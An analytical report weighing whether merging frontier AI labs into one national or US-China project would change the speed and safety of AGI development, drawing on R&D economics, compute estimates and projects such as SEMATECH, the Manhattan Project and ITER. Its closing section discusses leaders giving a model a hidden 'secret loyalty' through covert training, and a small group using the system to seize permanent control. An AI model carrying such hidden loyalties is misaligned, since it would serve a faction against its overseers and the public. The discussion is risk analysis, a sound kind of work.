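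The formula assumes that labs in the race learn nothing from each other. Suppose instead that each lab gets half the benefit of each rival's research. It then has the equivalent of three labs' research, its own plus half of the other four's, and merging raises that only to five. With *a* = 0.3 and the same 20% loss, the pooling gain falls from 1.30 to 0.93.

### How strongly does progress respond to research?

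Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a fuller version of this function. In their model, a lab improves its algorithms at the rate

θ*A*<sup>φ</sup>*F*(*K*, *L*)<sup>λ</sup>.

*A* is the quality of its current algorithms, θ is a constant, and φ determines whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better. *F* combines research compute *K* and labour *L* into one measure of effort. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for the inefficiency of many people working in parallel.

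If compute and labour both grow fivefold, so does *F*. Merging five equal labs therefore multiplies the rate of progress by 5<sup>λ</sup>, before any loss of efficiency, and λ has the same role as *a*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 for research in the economy as a whole. With that value, the merged lab would work 2.7 times as fast as one lab, even after a 20% loss of efficiency. But λ is hard to estimate, because progress per researcher also falls when the remaining ideas are harder to find.

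Trammell doubts that any fixed exponent can hold for very large increases. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try out improvements one after another. A fivefold increase is probably not that extreme. Frontier labs have been doubling or tripling their staff every year, so they have some experience absorbing new staff.

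A merger doesn't always add compute and labour in equal proportions, so it also matters whether one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated this by checking whether OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, compute and labour are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. (Above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other.) Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest training runs. Its estimated elasticity is about zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without more compute for experiments.

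In the basic model, a project that gains many researchers but few chips could still speed up a good deal, but in the second the new researchers would mostly wait for compute. In the second model, larger training runs also conflict with faster research. If a merged lab makes its training runs five times larger, its near-frontier experiments need five times as much compute, so it can't run any more of them than before. It would get a more capable AI without discovering better algorithms any faster.

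It's hard to choose between these models on the evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the return to human effort on a much smaller problem, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in labour. This figure doesn't measure the effect of hiring five times as many people at once. Trammell suggests giving the same kind of problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and seeing when they start to duplicate each other's work.

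### A head start or a faster pace?

Even if pooling made the joint project much faster at first, its speed advantage would shrink as it used up the easier discoveries and each further improvement took more work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling each year. At that rate of return, five times the research input would eventually produce algorithms about five times as efficient, a lead of about a year and a half of ordinary progress. The joint project would keep that lead but would extend it only if its inputs grew faster than a single lab's.

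*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a related model in which compute is the only input to research on algorithms. In that model, the long-run pace of progress depends on how fast compute grows, not on how much developers start with. If a merger gave developers five times the compute but then halved its growth rate, they would start ahead but eventually fall behind where a single lab would have been.

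AI's role in its own development could change this. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without growth in compute or staff if each extra point on the capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% for recent models, based on a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's engineers, which they consider an overestimate. But they also think the gain per point is rising. If it reached 15%, a small head start could keep growing, and pooling would speed up development when speed is most dangerous.

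Automation also changes what a joint project would pool. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. If AI supplies most of the labour, merging research staffs would mainly mean pooling chips. The supply of human researchers could still limit progress for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the tasks that only people can do slow overall progress.

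### Who has the compute?

The five largest frontier developers use different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each used in December 2025, counting research, training and running finished models. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
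| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together they had about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate it would reach 3.5 times its starting level in about 11 months, so merging all five would give the joint project roughly the compute that OpenAI alone would have a year later. If growth slowed to 50% a year, the merger would be worth about three years of growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a reason to expect some slowdown, since the leading labs' compute can't keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips for many more years.

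The labs could also get more compute without merging. All five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used only 10–15%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. Labs also rent from rivals, as Anthropic did when it took over all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. A government that wanted one lab to have several times as much compute could pay for it, so the extra money in Goldstein and Salib's proposal isn't really a benefit of pooling.

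The labs' chips wouldn't all work together easily, either. Most of Google's chips are its own design, Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, and OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia. A merged lab could run separate experiments on each kind, but it would have trouble combining them all in one training run. It would also have to keep serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

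A merger with China would add much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100 equivalents, while five American companies owned over 70%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. An older count of computing clusters by location, which Epoch AI published in May 2025, put China at 15% and the United States at about three-quarters. (Abecassis and colleagues' totals for both countries are far lower, presumably because they cover only some of the chips.)

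China's share may well keep shrinking. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Chinese chips also depend on software that Epoch AI describes as bug-prone and poorly documented, which would make them harder to use alongside American ones.

The next table applies the research function to different mergers, all with a 20% loss of efficiency.

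| *a* | Five equal labs | Five equal labs that already get half the benefit of rivals' research | The five developers above | OpenAI plus all Chinese-owned compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.67 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 1.12 |

Even under the last column's generous assumption that OpenAI would get every chip Chinese companies own, the merger only breaks even at *a* = 0.5. This weakens the case for a joint US-China lab. A merger of American companies would add the most compute, but it would leave out the country whose fear of falling behind might lead to war. Adding all of China's compute to that of the five American developers would raise the total only from 3.5 to 4.1 times OpenAI's. The Chinese partner, however, would gain enormously from access to American compute.

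China might contribute more in ideas. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 and China's was $12.4 billion, yet Chinese organisations produced 30 notable models to America's 50, according to The Next Web (2026). Chinese researchers evidently know how to do a lot with little money. But American labs can already use much of what a merger would bring them, because China produced 23% of the world's AI publications, nearly twice the American share, and companies such as DeepSeek release their models for anyone to study.

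The small gap between the two countries also suggests that ideas already spread between them. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI (2026). If progress depended only on a country's own compute, a country with a fourteenth of the leader's compute would be more than two years behind, but China trails by perhaps eight months. Better engineering could explain some of the difference, and national totals are a crude guide to what any single lab can use. But if imitation explains much of it, the lower gains in the table's third column are more accurate than those in the second.

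### Would a joint project try as hard?

The argument so far assumes that the partners would spend as much after merging as before. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents the classic model of how much firms choose to spend on research. Two firms first do research to lower their production costs, then compete to sell the same product. Some of the benefit of each firm's research spills over to its rival, so when a firm lowers its own cost by $1, its rival's cost falls by β, a fraction of a dollar.

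The firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and each firm's sales depend on twice its own cost reduction minus its rival's. When a firm's research lowers its own cost by $1 and its rival's by β dollars, its own sales rise in proportion to 2 − β, and its rival's change in proportion to 2β − 1. A firm acting alone considers only its own gain, while firms that cooperate on research consider the sum of the two effects, 1 + β. Cooperating firms therefore spend more on research than separate firms if 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which happens when β > ½. When β is below ½, each firm's research reduces the other's sales, so cooperating firms do less of it.

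d’Aspremont and Jacquemin stress that both results hold: cooperation raises research spending when spillovers are large and lowers it when they are small. Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008) found that the spillover has to be larger still if the firms compete on price. This creates a problem for the joint project. If AI labs already learn a lot from each other, cooperation should make them spend more, but they have fewer new ideas to exchange. If they learn little from each other, they have more to exchange but also more reason to cut back.

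A joint lab could avoid this problem by sharing everything. Then β becomes 1 and the combined benefit rises to 2, which is at least as much as a separate firm would count at any level of spillover. But this only works if the partners still compete to sell products. OpenSeek might allow that, since each country would get its own version of the model, but MAGIC would have no competitors. *R&D with spillovers* compares a monopoly with two firms. The monopoly always does more research if the spillover comes from research effort itself, but sometimes does less if it comes from finished results. AI companies learn from each other in both ways, through staff who change jobs and through finished products.

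In patent-race models, the winner takes a fixed prize, which gives rivals a reason to spend too much in total. Suppose the first lab to build AGI gets $100 billion, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. Five equal labs would each spend $16 billion, or $80 billion in total. Two labs would spend $50 billion in total, and a single merged lab would win with almost no spending.

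If competing labs' spending only affects which of them wins, most of it is wasted, and a merger would save that money. But if the spending also brings the discovery forward, a merged lab that cared only about profit would spend less and take longer. Frontier labs also depend heavily on outside investors, who are paying partly for a chance to beat the other labs. OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. A government could replace the investors' money, but it would have to do so every year, even as leaders and budgets changed.

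Competition doesn't always increase innovation. A firm with no hope of catching up may stop trying, and a firm whose discoveries are easy to copy has little reason to make them. IPdigIT (2010), a blog on the economics of innovation, concludes that either rivalry or cooperation can work better, depending largely on how much one firm's research benefits others. The leading AI labs are closely matched and are increasing their compute several times over every year, so they very likely have an incentive to hurry.

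### Pooling safety research

The case for pooling safety research is stronger. A lab that discovers how to control advanced AI protects everyone, including its rivals, so the spillover is large. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's reasoning implies that separate labs will then spend too little and that cooperation will make them spend more. A company also gives up less by sharing a test for dangerous behaviour than by sharing a method that improves its products. Nobody seems to have measured the gain from pooling safety research either.

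A merger could speed up safety research more than capability research if it also raised the share of effort spent on safety. Suppose each of five labs spends 10% of its research effort on safety, and the joint project spends 30%. The project puts 15 times as much effort into safety as one lab did, but only 3.9 times as much into capabilities. With *a* = 0.3 and a 20% loss of efficiency, safety research goes 1.8 times as fast as it did at one lab, and capability research 1.2 times as fast. With *a* = 0.1, safety research speeds up by 5% but capability research slows by 8%, so the joint project could take longer to build AGI than a lab in the race.

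The labs could also pool only their safety research. With *a* = 0.3 and the same loss, safety research would go 30% faster without directly speeding up capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, where safety research initially advances at half the top speed of AI development, this would raise *g* from 0.5 to 0.65. Development that keeps pace with safety would then take 1.54 times as long as a race, instead of twice as long. The labs may therefore be able to get much of a merger's safety benefit without merging.

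Research on safety and capabilities overlaps. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that share some projects and compete on others. It finds that what firms learn from the shared work helps their private research, and that doing more of either kind leads them to do more of the other. Labs that pooled safety research on how models reason, for example, might use the results to build more capable models.

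Pooling could also make safety research less thorough. Forethought points out that rivals have a reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety work that makes them look responsible. A joint project would lose those incentives. It might also use one alignment method for all its models, so an unnoticed flaw would affect all of them. Separate teams free to attack each other's methods would reduce that risk, but they would duplicate some work.

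## What do past joint research projects show about speed and safety?

Estimates of the gain from pooling research come from models, but rivals have also pooled research in practice. The best-measured case is SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chip makers formed in 1987, when Japanese competitors were taking their markets. It spent about $200 million a year, nearly half of it from the Defense Department. Member firms lent it more than half of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months at a time. SEMATECH worked only on manufacturing methods. It could not sell chips, and its members kept competing with each other.

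### SEMATECH

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compared the research spending of SEMATECH members with that of other American chip firms. In theory, joining could have raised a firm's spending, or lowered it by sparing the firm duplicated work. Irwin and Klenow estimated that members cut their research spending by about 1.4% of sales, even counting their payments to SEMATECH. In 1991 that came to about $300 million, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

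If members still learned as much as before, the subsidy helped them get $2.5 billion worth of research for $2.2 billion of their own money. They took that gain as savings, and a joint AI project could likewise end up cheaper than a race without being any faster. Irwin and Klenow also estimated SEMATECH's effect on the growth of output per worker. Their estimates range from −0.4 to +5.8 percentage points a year, with standard errors of about 4 or 5 points, so SEMATECH may have helped a great deal or not at all.

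Even the result on spending is uncertain. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reanalyzed the original data and found substantial errors, including a reported cut of 1.04% that should have been about 0.01%. Only 6 of the 14 members were in the sample, and a dozen of the other firms did not make chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the estimates remained imprecise. They think members probably did spend somewhat less. They also point out that sharing can increase research, because firms that split the cost of the early stages may start projects that used to be too expensive. They are most confident that members kept paying after the subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before.

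*Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) has the best evidence on speed. In 1992 SEMATECH set out to shorten the time between generations of chip-making technology, which had been about three years. Chip makers and their suppliers began to publish joint "roadmaps" showing which tools the next generation would need, when each had to be ready, and which problems could delay the rest. The next generation arrived a year earlier than the 1994 roadmap had planned, and the two after that came at two-year intervals. Flamm calculates that shortening the interval from three years to two would make the cost of a transistor fall by about 41% a year instead of 30%.

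Flamm doubts that SEMATECH deserves all the credit. Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were also pressuring American firms, and simply announcing a faster schedule may have persuaded suppliers to keep to it. The roadmaps coordinated companies that stayed separate, so if the roadmaps did speed up the industry, they are better evidence for shared planning than for a merger.

### The Manhattan Project

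The United States, Britain and Canada pooled their nuclear research during the Second World War because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The US Army took charge in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, only slightly later than planners had hoped. But the project cost about $2 billion, while the programme President Roosevelt approved in December 1942 had listed about $500 million of spending.

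General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, spent much of the extra money on parallel approaches. He funded several methods of making bomb material at once, and when one design for a plutonium bomb failed in 1944, scientists were already working on another. A merged AI project could also fund more than one approach in case some fail.

The United States and Britain shared only some of their atomic research. American officials cut off most of the exchange in early 1943, and Roosevelt and Churchill restored it that August. The two countries excluded the Soviet Union, although it was their ally in the war. It still learned a great deal, partly from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team and spied for the Soviets. Sharing research with Britain had therefore also helped the Soviet Union, which became the two countries' next rival.

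The Manhattan Project began as a rush because the Allies feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany gave up on a crash programme in 1942, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had strong evidence that it had no bomb. The Manhattan Project still carried on at full speed. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because Germany had no bomb.

The Manhattan Project's best-known safety decision concerned the risk of igniting the atmosphere. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion could set off a reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others correctly calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, and work went on. But secrecy meant that only insiders could check the reasoning. The fullest written version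 dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, and even that report recommended more work on the question.

In 1954, American bomb designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the fallout poisoned Pacific islanders and a Japanese fishing crew. This error on a more ordinary question makes the correct answer about the atmosphere weaker evidence that the scientists had a reliable way of checking.

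Secrecy also created more ordinary dangers. The Army had not told workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, what the material they handled was for, so they did not know that storing too much of it together could start a chain reaction. Physicists visiting from Los Alamos noticed the problem and had to persuade officers to explain the physics. Brundage's proposal to divide up a joint project's technical secrets could cause similar trouble if it kept safety staff from knowing what the systems around them could do.

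### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project is more useful for testing the effect of a rival, because its rival appeared halfway through. It began in 1990 as a public effort to read human DNA within 15 years for about $3 billion, and grew to include laboratories in six countries. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, soon named Celera, that planned to finish in three years for about a tenth of the price.

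Within months the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft before then. In 1999 it moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public project finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its original plan, at a cost of about $2.7 billion.

Competition from Celera very likely helped speed up the public genome project, which announced its new deadlines soon after Venter's challenge. But the project also concentrated most of its work in five large centres, and much faster sequencing machines came onto the market at about the same time. A sister company of Celera sold these machines to both sides. It is harder to judge how fast Celera would have been alone, because it used the public project's data, which was posted online within a day.

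The race to sequence the human genome produced a rough answer early and a good one later, as in Hill and Stein's study of protein structures. The 2000 draft had many gaps, and scientists spent three more years closing most of them. The delay was safe because an unfilled gap in a DNA sequence does no harm.

The project also set aside 3% to 5% of its budget to study the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. From 1993, American law required the National Institutes of Health to spend at least 5% of its genome money this way, so managers under pressure from Celera could not move that money to sequencing. A joint AI project could protect its safety budget with a similar rule, though it would not guarantee that managers took the results into account.

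### CERN's Large Hadron Collider

In 1994, CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide at very high energies. According to Chatham House, the project involved over 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of institutions. By 2001, the accelerator was about a fifth over budget. CERN planned to start it in 2005 but did not do so until September 2008. Nine days later, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets let several tonnes of helium escape. Nobody was hurt, but repairs took 14 months.

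The collider did have a rival, the Tevatron near Chicago, which was also looking for the Higgs boson. The Tevatron's energy was much lower, so CERN could fall years behind schedule and still expect to find the particle first, which it did in 2012.

CERN examined the worst-case risks in public. Before the collider started, two groups of physicists, reporting in 2003 and 2008, studied whether it could create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. Their main argument was that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Sun. Critics reasonably objected that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars have survived even though they are dense enough to stop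 the fast black holes.

CERN's safety review of the Large Hadron Collider was a better process than the one at Los Alamos because anyone could read and challenge the argument before the collider was running. It was not fully independent, since most of the people who wrote the 2008 report worked at CERN. AI developers could copy the openness, but they have no evidence for the safety of superintelligent systems comparable to cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions in nature for billions of years without harm.

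### Why ITER is so late

People who warn against joint projects usually cite ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that China, Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* traces the project to a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States left in 1998 because of the price, and a cheaper design cut the estimate to €5 billion. After the Americans returned in 2003, the partners spent 18 months arguing over where to build the reactor.

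The cost estimate for ITER, the international fusion reactor, had tripled by 2010. The partners had hoped to switch on the reactor in 2016, but in 2024 they set a new date of 2034, at an extra cost of €5 billion. Experiments with the full fusion fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, should begin in 2039. The machine that starts in 2034 will be more complete than the one in the earlier plans, so the delay is somewhat less serious than the 18-year gap suggests.

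Some of the delay comes from how the members share the work. They make 90% of their contributions in parts and buildings instead of money, which lets every member gain industrial experience in fusion, according to ITER's *Manufacturing*. In *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, Bernard Bigot, who became director-general in 2015, described the problems this caused in building the reactor's steel vessel. Europe was to make seven of the vessel's nine sections, and South Korea the other two. The contractors used different techniques and tolerances and repeated each other's quality tests. Every change to one part forced changes to others, and the resulting arguments had already cost tens of millions of euros.

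Nobody had the authority to settle those arguments. Each member bought its parts through its own agency, which was legally independent of the central organization, and the heads of ITER's departments also represented their governments. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reports that a 2013 management review called the leadership "weak". Bigot accepted the job only on the condition that he have authority over the whole project. The members could be flexible when they had to be. For example, South Korea eventually made four vessel sections, the last two under a direct contract with the central organization, according to ITER's *4th Korean vacuum vessel sector delivered*.

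The schedule still slipped by another nine years after Bigot's reforms, partly for reasons that had little to do with national quotas. The pandemic disrupted suppliers, and engineers found cracks in cooling pipes. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly because of concerns about radiation shielding. The halt delayed the work, but it is an encouraging precedent for safety because a national regulator was able to stop a project belonging to seven powerful members.

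ITER has done better since it adopted the new schedule. ITER (2025) reported that work was slightly ahead of plan and under its expected cost. In July 2026 crews installed the sixth of the reactor's nine modules almost half a year early, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*, although the dates for 2034 and 2039 have not changed. A schedule written after decades of delay is easier to keep. ITER also now has competition, which it lacked for most of its history. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026) counts 66 private fusion projects, most of them American.

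### Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite organization that MacAskill takes as a model, was much quicker. Its founders signed an agreement in August 1964. Intelsat had a satellite in orbit by April 1965 and covered the whole world by July 1969. The United States supplied most of the technology and held a majority of the votes. It was years ahead of Europe and the Soviet Union in communications satellites, so its partners had more to gain by joining than by competing.

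Intelsat's members divided control of the technology according to how dangerous it was. Any member could build ground stations, but launches stayed under central control because a satellite launch site could also be used for long-range missiles. The permanent agreement of 1971 kept Intelsat's satellites out of military use, though governments built separate ones for their armed forces.

Intelsat had no serious commercial rival in its early years, so a joint project can evidently move fast without one. However, the United States wanted a Cold War success, and engineers had flown working communications satellites before Intelsat existed. Its members were mainly building a network from known technology, which is easier to schedule than research. Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted until the 1980s, when its main sponsor, the United States, decided to allow private competitors.

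### The Baruch Plan

Nobody has ever run a joint project with a monopoly on a dangerous technology, but the United States proposed one in 1946. The idea came from a committee under the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, was its most influential scientist. An international Atomic Development Authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs. Countries could still have done safe work, such as medical research, under licence.

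The committee preferred ownership to inspection for two reasons. Inspectors visiting a national plant would have to work out whether its owners meant to build bombs, but if only the Authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. An Authority that did its own research would also attract good scientists and know how to recognize cheating. It would spread its plants around the world so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

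Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added that no great power could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

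The main dispute was over the order of the steps. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb programme while the United States kept its weapons and its knowledge of how to make them. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could also have been punished by a majority vote of countries friendly to the United States. The United States expected to keep its monopoly for years and saw no reason to disarm in return for a promise. It tested two more bombs in the Pacific during the talks. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he might well have rejected any plan that let foreigners inspect his country. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

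### What made the fast projects fast?

| Project | Time against plan | Cost against plan | Outside rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | One chip generation arrived a year early | About $200 million a year, with no final budget | Japanese, later Korean and Taiwanese, firms |
| Manhattan Project | Slightly late | About four times the 1942 plan | Germany, or so its leaders feared |
| Human Genome Project | Two years early | About 10% under | Celera, from 1998 |
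| Large Hadron Collider | Three years late, then 14 months of repairs | Accelerator about a fifth over by 2001 | The weaker Tevatron |
| ITER | About 18 years late | At least four times the 2001 estimate | None until recently |
| Intelsat | World coverage in five years | An ongoing service, with no final budget | None at first |

The Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project both went faster because of a rival, real or imagined. This complicates the argument that a joint AI project would be fast, since the main purpose of such a project is to include the rivals. OpenSeek would still have competitors, but MAGIC would have none and might drift as ITER did. A rival doesn't guarantee speed, though. SEMATECH faced Japanese competition from the beginning and still kept changing direction in its early years.

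Joint ownership does not seem to explain why some projects are slow. The United States started a larger collider than CERN's, mostly with its own money, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after the estimated cost more than doubled. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser fusion laboratory, opened in 2009, years late and far over budget. CERN's members pay mainly in cash to a single laboratory that builds the accelerator, and the accelerator's delay was modest by comparison. The Manhattan Project had one commander, while ITER divided the work to suit its members and gave nobody the power to overrule them. That probably explains a good part of ITER's extra delay, although a fusion reactor is also unusually hard to build.

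A joint AI project would repeat ITER's mistake if each government insisted on building part of the system to give its own industry experience. But delays would do less harm than they do in building a reactor, because if one data centre were late, the project would have less compute but could still use the others. Chatham House points out that AI chips and servers are modular, so a new institution could add capacity much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects could.

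The projects under less time pressure generally handled safety better. CERN published its risk assessment before starting the collider, and ITER stopped when its regulator had doubts, whereas the Manhattan Project checked its largest risk in secret during a war. This fits the argument that haste is dangerous, but a wartime bomb project would have been secretive even without a rival close behind, and no protest could have forced it to publish.

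These are also only a few famous cases. People remember the Manhattan Project because it worked, while many joint efforts that achieved nothing are left out of the comparison. Whether a project finishes on time also depends on how optimistic its plan was. Perhaps most important, none of these projects built something that could take over the research. A half-finished reactor does not help engineers finish it, so a year's delay at ITER sets the project back about a year. If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, a year's delay could set a joint project back much more than that.

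## Would a joint project be safer than a race or a nonproliferation agreement?

A joint project could reduce risk in four ways. It would have no close rival to beat, it could use a longer lead to pause, its members would share what they learned about safety, and thieves would have fewer sets of model weights to steal. Forethought assessed these claims for a merger of all Western AGI projects into one. Its researchers found the overall effect very unclear, but their best guess was that the merger would do harm, mainly by concentrating power.

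That analysis leaves China outside the merger. If China were a member, some of the objections would disappear, but others would get worse.

### No rival, and a longer lead

Developers disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide for everyone. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose five labs have each built a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one lab releases its system is 41%. If the labs merge and make a single decision, the chance falls to 10%. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone rushing, so a merger could help even if the race models overstate the risk from haste. But a merger covers only the developers that join. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

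It would also be easier for a single project to keep its own rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one list of capabilities at which work must stop, and it would have no domestic competitors to give it a reason to relax the list.

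Forethought's researchers expect this benefit to be modest, because governments could regulate separate companies instead. A joint project should then be compared with well-regulated competition, which is less dangerous than an unrestrained race. They admit that good regulation is hard and that they may be wrong to count on it.

A longer lead would give developers time to stop and check their work. Forethought thinks that time would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence. Brundage argues that if the lead were large enough, small projects could not catch up even if they ignored safety completely.

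Whether a Western merger would lengthen the lead depends on China's response. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at about seven months. Suppose the leading American company would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 31. If a merger makes American research 1.17 times as fast (the middle estimate for the five largest developers), AGI arrives after 20.5 months and the lead grows to 10.5 months. But if China merges its own labs and speeds up by the same proportion, it reaches AGI after 26.5 months, which reduces the lead to six months and leaves everyone less time to prepare.

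Forethought's researchers think China would probably respond to a merger by speeding up, and might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. They concede that China may not have enough compute to respond, which looks plausible now that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute. In that case, a merger would lengthen the American lead.

The project would still have to use its lead to pause. A government that merged its AI companies to beat China might find it politically harder to stop just before winning, even if its lead were easily long enough to allow it. A joint US-China lab would avoid both this problem and the risk of provoking China to speed up, because neither country would be trying to beat the other.

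### Shared findings and stolen weights

Brundage points out that the best safety engineer now helps only one project, which may not be the one with the most dangerous systems. Sharing good safety methods would get them to the projects where they matter most. Rendall and colleagues add that joint research would make it more likely that whoever deploys superintelligence first knows how to align it. But they think such research might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail, which weakens the case for a merger. Rivals can publish a method for detecting deception without combining their laboratories. A merger would mainly help with findings that a company can't explain without revealing how its best model works.

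The case for a merger is stronger on security. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards and build on it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. According to Brundage, AI data centres today are either large and insecure or small and secure. A merged project would have fewer systems to guard, more money to protect them, and closer access to government expertise.

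A merged project would also be a more attractive target. If each of five labs has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 23%. A merged project would be safer by this measure unless the extra attention made theft more than four and a half times as likely as at each separate lab. In practice the margin is smaller, because a model stolen from the fifth-best lab would do less damage than one stolen from the merged project. Forethought also expects attacks to begin earlier, before the defences are ready, and notes that a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect.

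Its researchers conclude that a merger would be better at keeping model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them. A US-China lab would remove that motive by giving China access. Sharing access makes sense if the main danger is that one country falls behind, but not if it is that more people control the system.

Adding allies has a similar drawback. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) ranks an allied project as less secure than a national one but more secure than a corporate one. Governments could also require strong security without a merger. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, companies would remain separate, but their data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying the weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for USB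 drives.

### Who would control the project

A single project would have far more power than any one company has today, and Forethought's researchers describe how its leaders might misuse it. Competing companies have to sell their best models to keep up with each other, but a monopoly could keep its best model for itself. Its leaders could also give the model a secret loyalty, meaning hidden training that makes it serve a particular person or group. With no rival project, fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to discover this. The project would probably also work closely with the president, which would remove another independent centre of power. In the worst case, a small group could use the system to seize permanent control.

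Designers could limit the project's power. For example, it might do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. But the government could cancel such a rule, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive. Forethought's researchers have seen no plan that would reliably stop a powerful project from ignoring its limits.

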